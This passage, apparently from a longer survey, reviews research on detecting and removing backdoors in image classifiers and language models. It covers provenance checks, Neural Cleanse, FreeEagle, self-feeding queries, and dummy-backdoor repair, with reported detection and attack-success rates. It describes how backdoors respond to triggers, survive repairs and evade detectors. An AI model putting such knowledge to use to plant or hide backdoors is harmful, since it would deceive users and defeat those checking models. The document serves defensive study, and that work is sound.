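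Keeping data secret can also hurt defenders, because most detectors need clean examples of the model's task. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *FREEEAGLE* that people who upload models to marketplaces often provide no test data. Suitable replacements are hard to find for private tasks such as diagnosing a rare disease. Defenders may therefore have no data to check a model with, even though an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor using unrelated images.

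### What defenders need

| The defender has | Example | What the defender looks for |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted original | Checksum, comparison of parameters | Any change since the developer released the model |
| The training set | SCAn | A class whose pictures vary in an unusual way |
| Parameters and clean data | Neural Cleanse, ABS | A small patch, or a few neurons, that can force one label |
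| Parameters only | FreeEagle, DF-TND | A class that the model favours abnormally |
| Inputs from a model in use | STRIP, Februus | A label that depends on one feature of the input |
| Queries only | Self-feeding | Malicious replies to ordinary prompts |

Inspecting the training set can't reveal a backdoor that someone added to the finished model, since the poisoned examples were never in that set. Checking inputs as they arrive can catch an attacker using the backdoor, but the user has to deploy the model before knowing whether it is safe. Fu and colleagues consider that risk unacceptable for uses such as self-driving cars.

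### Checking where a model came from

A provenance check tests whether a file is the one its developer released. The developer publishes a checksum computed from all the file's bytes, and the user repeats the calculation on the downloaded copy. With a modern cryptographic hash function, changing even one parameter gives a different checksum. An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the checksum beside it, so some developers add a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce.

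This check would expose the insider in the door lock example, whatever data or method the insider used. It would miss a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it, so it would not catch a malicious trainer or data supplier, or someone who uploads a poisoned model under their own name.

A user with a trusted checkpoint (a saved copy of the original parameters) can also subtract its parameters from those of the suspect model. Embedding poisoning would be easy to spot this way, because it changes only one word's embedding. Copying the original values back would remove the backdoor. The comparison is much less useful when the publisher has openly fine-tuned the model.

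Sometimes the user has no trusted checkpoint. The original may be private, or the developer may have trained the model on poisoned data from the start. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) says that people who download models from public repositories often can't get a clean original. The user then has to look for the backdoor in the model itself.

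### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, needs the parameters and a small set of clean pictures. For each class $k$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give label $k$ to all of these pictures. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_{M,\Delta}\;\sum_x \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\Delta),\,k\big)+\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1,$$

where the mask $M$ and the pixel values $\Delta$ describe the patch, as in CleanSheet, and the last term penalises a large mask. In a clean model, it usually takes a large patch to turn everyone's photograph into "Ben". If the model has a backdoor with Ben as the target, a patch about the size of the trigger may be enough. Neural Cleanse flags a model when one class needs an unusually small patch.

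Fu and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse with their detector, FreeEagle, and four other detectors. They trained thousands of clean and backdoored image classifiers. For each combination of dataset and attack, they used 30% of the models to set a threshold that flagged at most 5% of clean ones, then measured error rates on the rest.

Half of the tests used backdoors that respond to the trigger only on inputs from certain source classes. In the lock example, such a trigger might make the model label Ana as Ben without changing anyone else's label. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that each detector found when the trigger was a small patch. False-positive rates were at most 5%.

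| Dataset | Neural Cleanse, all classes | FreeEagle, all classes | Neural Cleanse, source classes | FreeEagle, source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | 100 | 99 | 21 | 89 |
| ImageNet subset (20) | 75 | 99 | 0 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 90 | 98 | 7 | 71 |
| MNIST (10) | 83 | 97 | 23 | 78 |

Neural Cleanse did well on backdoors that affect every class but missed most of the others, because it looks for a patch that works on all pictures. It also took half an hour to ten hours per model, while FreeEagle took at most 18 minutes.

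### FreeEagle: detection without clean data

FreeEagle needs the parameters but no pictures. It splits the classifier in two at one of its layers and examines only the later part, $g$. For each class $c$, it starts from random numbers and adjusts them until they form a set of features $r_c$ that $g$ assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$r_c=\arg\min_r\;\mathcal{L}\big(g(r),\,c\big)+\lambda\lVert r\rVert$$

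The second term keeps the numbers small. FreeEagle then records the probabilities that $g$ gives to all the other classes. A backdoor teaches the later layers to let the trigger's features override those of the true class. Fu and colleagues found that this leaves a slight preference for the target class even when no trigger is present. If $v_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ across the features made for the other classes, the anomaly score is

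$$A=\frac{\max(v)-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1},$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of the values $v_k$. Suppose the quartiles are 0.001 and 0.003 and the highest value is 0.011. The score is then $0.008/0.002=4$. Clean models for colour pictures score around 1, so this one would look suspicious.

An unusually low score is also suspicious. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, raise each other's values in clean models. A weak backdoor can add another high value, which brings the quartiles closer to the maximum and lowers the score. One backdoored model scored only 0.397. FreeEagle therefore measures how far the score is from the typical value in either direction.

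Someone inspecting a model doesn't know which attack to expect. When Fu and colleagues pooled their results across all models and attacks, FreeEagle found 65% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse found 28% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. If a repository held 1,000 models, ten of them backdoored, FreeEagle would find six or seven of the ten at these rates and also flag about 40 clean models. Roughly six out of seven warnings would be false.

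FreeEagle's inspection of a model is data-free, but the researchers chose its threshold using clean and backdoored models they had trained for the same tasks. The owner of a repository may have no such models for a private task. The researchers also report that FreeEagle works less well when there are few classes, because it has fewer values to compare. They suggest that labelled examples are easier to collect for tasks with few classes, so detectors that need clean data become practical.

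The FreeEagle study also tested attackers who knew about the detector and adapted to it. In the worst cases, detection fell to 44% for traffic signs and 43% for CIFAR-10, although the traffic-sign backdoor then worked only about 5% of the time. All the backdoored models in the study came from attackers who controlled both the training data and the training process, so the results don't show how well FreeEagle would detect a backdoor planted later with substitute data.

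### Detection by queries alone

Hasan and Hossain tested what a user can learn without access to the parameters. Their method, self-feeding, begins with an ordinary prompt such as a request for a joke. The model's reply becomes the next prompt, for up to ten steps, and a program scans each reply for signs of malicious behaviour.

They fine-tuned six language models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran 20 starting prompts on both the clean and backdoored version of each. Self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models. It revealed a backdoor in only 23 of the 120 combinations of model and prompt (19.2%), but a user needs just one of the 20 prompts to work. Sending the same prompt ten times revealed a backdoor in only one of the 120 combinations.

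The method also produced two false positives, both on the clean version of Llama-3.2. In one, the model listed surveillance cameras among the uses of AI, and the program flagged this as the "surveillance" backdoor. The only detection on the backdoored Llama-3.2 was in the same category and began with the prompt "What is AI?", so it may have been another accidental match. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false positives, but the researchers found that cutoff in the same data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

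A larger problem is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples were backdoor examples. The researchers explain that feeding a model its own replies leads it to write the kind of prompt it saw in training, and most of those prompts contained triggers. They cite 1% to 3% as the poisoning rate in realistic attacks but did not test such rates, and they warn that the method could work much less well at those rates. The method also found nothing in Gemma-3.

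A user who can see the probability of each token has more information for detecting a backdoor. Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT, a 2025 scanner that uses these probabilities, achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. This means a randomly chosen backdoored model scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time.

### Defences against data-free backdoors

Lv and colleagues tried five existing defences on their attack, and none worked well:

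| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Could not detect large triggers |
| ABS | 66.7% false positives |
| MNTD | 43.75% accuracy in telling clean from backdoored models |
| STRIP | Accepted 96.05% of the inputs it should have rejected |
| Februus | Damaged clean accuracy and left an attack success rate of 43.13% |

These results don't show that planting a backdoor without task data makes it harder to find, because some of the same detectors also did badly on backdoors made with ordinary poisoned training data in tests by Fu and colleagues. STRIP found no more than 34% of the models whose trigger was a photo filter or negative colours, and ABS found only 37% to 71% of those whose trigger was a patch that worked on every class. Neural Cleanse found 68% to 100% of the models whose trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image and worked on every class, so a large trigger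 doesn't always defeat it. It found at most 33% when the same kind of trigger worked only on certain source classes.

Claims that a backdoor can't be found or removed apply only to particular defences and conditions. For example, Cao et al.'s claims don't cover a user who compares the model file with a trusted original and finds the edited weights.

### Defences against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, their attack on encoders that the victim will fine-tune. The results below are for ResNet-50 and aerial photographs, except for one test on CLIP. The team checked five backdoored encoders before the victim's fine-tuning and five models after it. DECREE, which reconstructs triggers from an encoder, flagged none of them. Neural Cleanse flagged one fine-tuned model, but the true target was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious.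 Neither detector flagged any of ten clean models.

They also tried to repair the models without first detecting the backdoor. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. MIMIC trains a new encoder to match a reference encoder, which should be clean. When no clean encoder was available, they used a pruned one as the reference. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column shows the rate after clean fine-tuning, either the victim's first round or an extra one.

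| Repair | Model repaired | After repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Released encoder | 0.01 | 87.05 |
| Fine-Pruning | Released encoder | 0.16 | 60.46 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Released encoder | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Released encoder | 3.80 | 47.49 |
| Fine-Pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 0.33 | 6.70 |
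| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 2.89 | 25.06 |

A low backdoor success rate immediately after repair can be misleading, because further training on clean data partly restored the backdoor in every case. Pruning the fine-tuned model also lowered clean accuracy from 92.87% to 61.69%, and the extra training that restored accuracy brought back some of the backdoor. With a clean reference encoder, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning was less than half the rate with a pruned one. But a user who has a clean copy of the released encoder can fine-tune that copy instead of repairing the altered one.

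Two newer defences did no better. MARTINI, which reconstructs triggered examples and retrains the model on their correct labels, left the attack with a success rate of 81.50% after clean fine-tuning. DeDe, which filters suspicious inputs, rejected 79% to 89% of clean inputs and was barely better than chance at telling them from triggered ones.

CLIP-Inspector (2026) did work. It reconstructs a trigger using pictures unrelated to the model's task, then repairs the model with that trigger. After the researchers adapted it to their setting, it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and lowered the attack success rate to 2.15%, with clean accuracy at 95.07%. Five models is a small sample, though, and a detector that finds only 55% of backdoored models would still find all five about 5% of the time. CLIP-Inspector also works only on CLIP, which was already harder to backdoor than ResNet-50. Jin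 and colleagues suggest developing similar defences for other architectures.

### Why the behaviour can outlast its trigger

One common repair is to reconstruct the trigger, add it to clean pictures and fine-tune the model to label them correctly. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may disable only one way of activating the backdoor. Many pictures can produce similar features inside a classifier, so other patterns may have the same effect as the trigger.

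To test this, they measured how the trigger changes a model's features. Let $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ be the average features of clean pictures and $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ the average for the same pictures with the trigger. The backdoor direction is

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{trig}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}\rVert}.$$

In a CIFAR-10 model with a *BadNets* backdoor, moving the features of 100 clean pictures in this direction, without adding the trigger, raised the average probability of the target label. It rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% after the full distance.

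They then searched for small changes to each picture that produced the target label and moved its features in this direction. These "alternative triggers" often still worked after a repair. BAN, a 2024 defence that fine-tunes a model while disturbing its neurons, cut the original trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 8% to 21%, close to the 10% expected by chance, but alternative triggers succeeded 74% to 87% of the time. After another repair, NAD, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 10% of the time and alternative triggers 63% to 85%. Fine-tuning on the original trigger with correct labels left a similar gap between the original and alternative triggers for most of the attacks they tried.

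We can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% success rate comes from the remaining backdoor, because small changes computed for a particular picture can mislead even a normally trained classifier. Abad and colleagues showed that the original triggers had almost no effect on clean models, but their main results don't include the same search for alternative triggers on those models. They also note that they computed each alternative trigger for one picture and one model, and have yet to find a single pattern that works on many.

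### Removing an unknown backdoor from a language model

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tries to use this overlap between triggers to repair language models. The defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger but knows the backdoor's purpose, such as making the model answer harmful requests. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same purpose and a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse requests that contain this dummy trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same internal changes, removing the dummy backdoor should weaken the unknown one too.

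To check for shared changes, the researchers compared how different triggers altered the model's internal values. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings. It was 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as an inserted string and a writing style. The researchers caution that some of this similarity may come from similarity in the outputs.

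The table compares the method with five other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It gives the percentage of 99 harmful requests that the model did not refuse when they contained the attacker's trigger. The researchers identified refusals by keywords.

| Defence | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
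| Pruning | 74.75 | 91.92 | 70.71 |
| 4-bit quantization | 82.83 | 87.88 | 68.69 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

BEEAR weakened the inserted-string backdoor, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With the dummy backdoor, Llama's scores rose slightly. The method also worked on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, although Mistral's helpfulness fell by about half a point when the defender repaired a finished model.

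The models' behaviour before the repair also supports the idea that a backdoor can respond to more than its own trigger. In the Llama model with the inserted-string backdoor, the dummy trigger worked on 33.33% of harmful requests before any training on it, compared with a rate of 5.05% without any trigger. For Qwen, the figures were 34.34% and 14.14%.

The main limitation is that the defender has to know the backdoor's purpose. In one test, a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, but note that this would take more computation and might make the model less useful. They have not tested the defence against attackers who know about it. They measured success rates only for the attacker's trigger, the dummy trigger and requests with no trigger,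 so their results don't show whether a search like the one by Abad and colleagues would find another trigger that still works.
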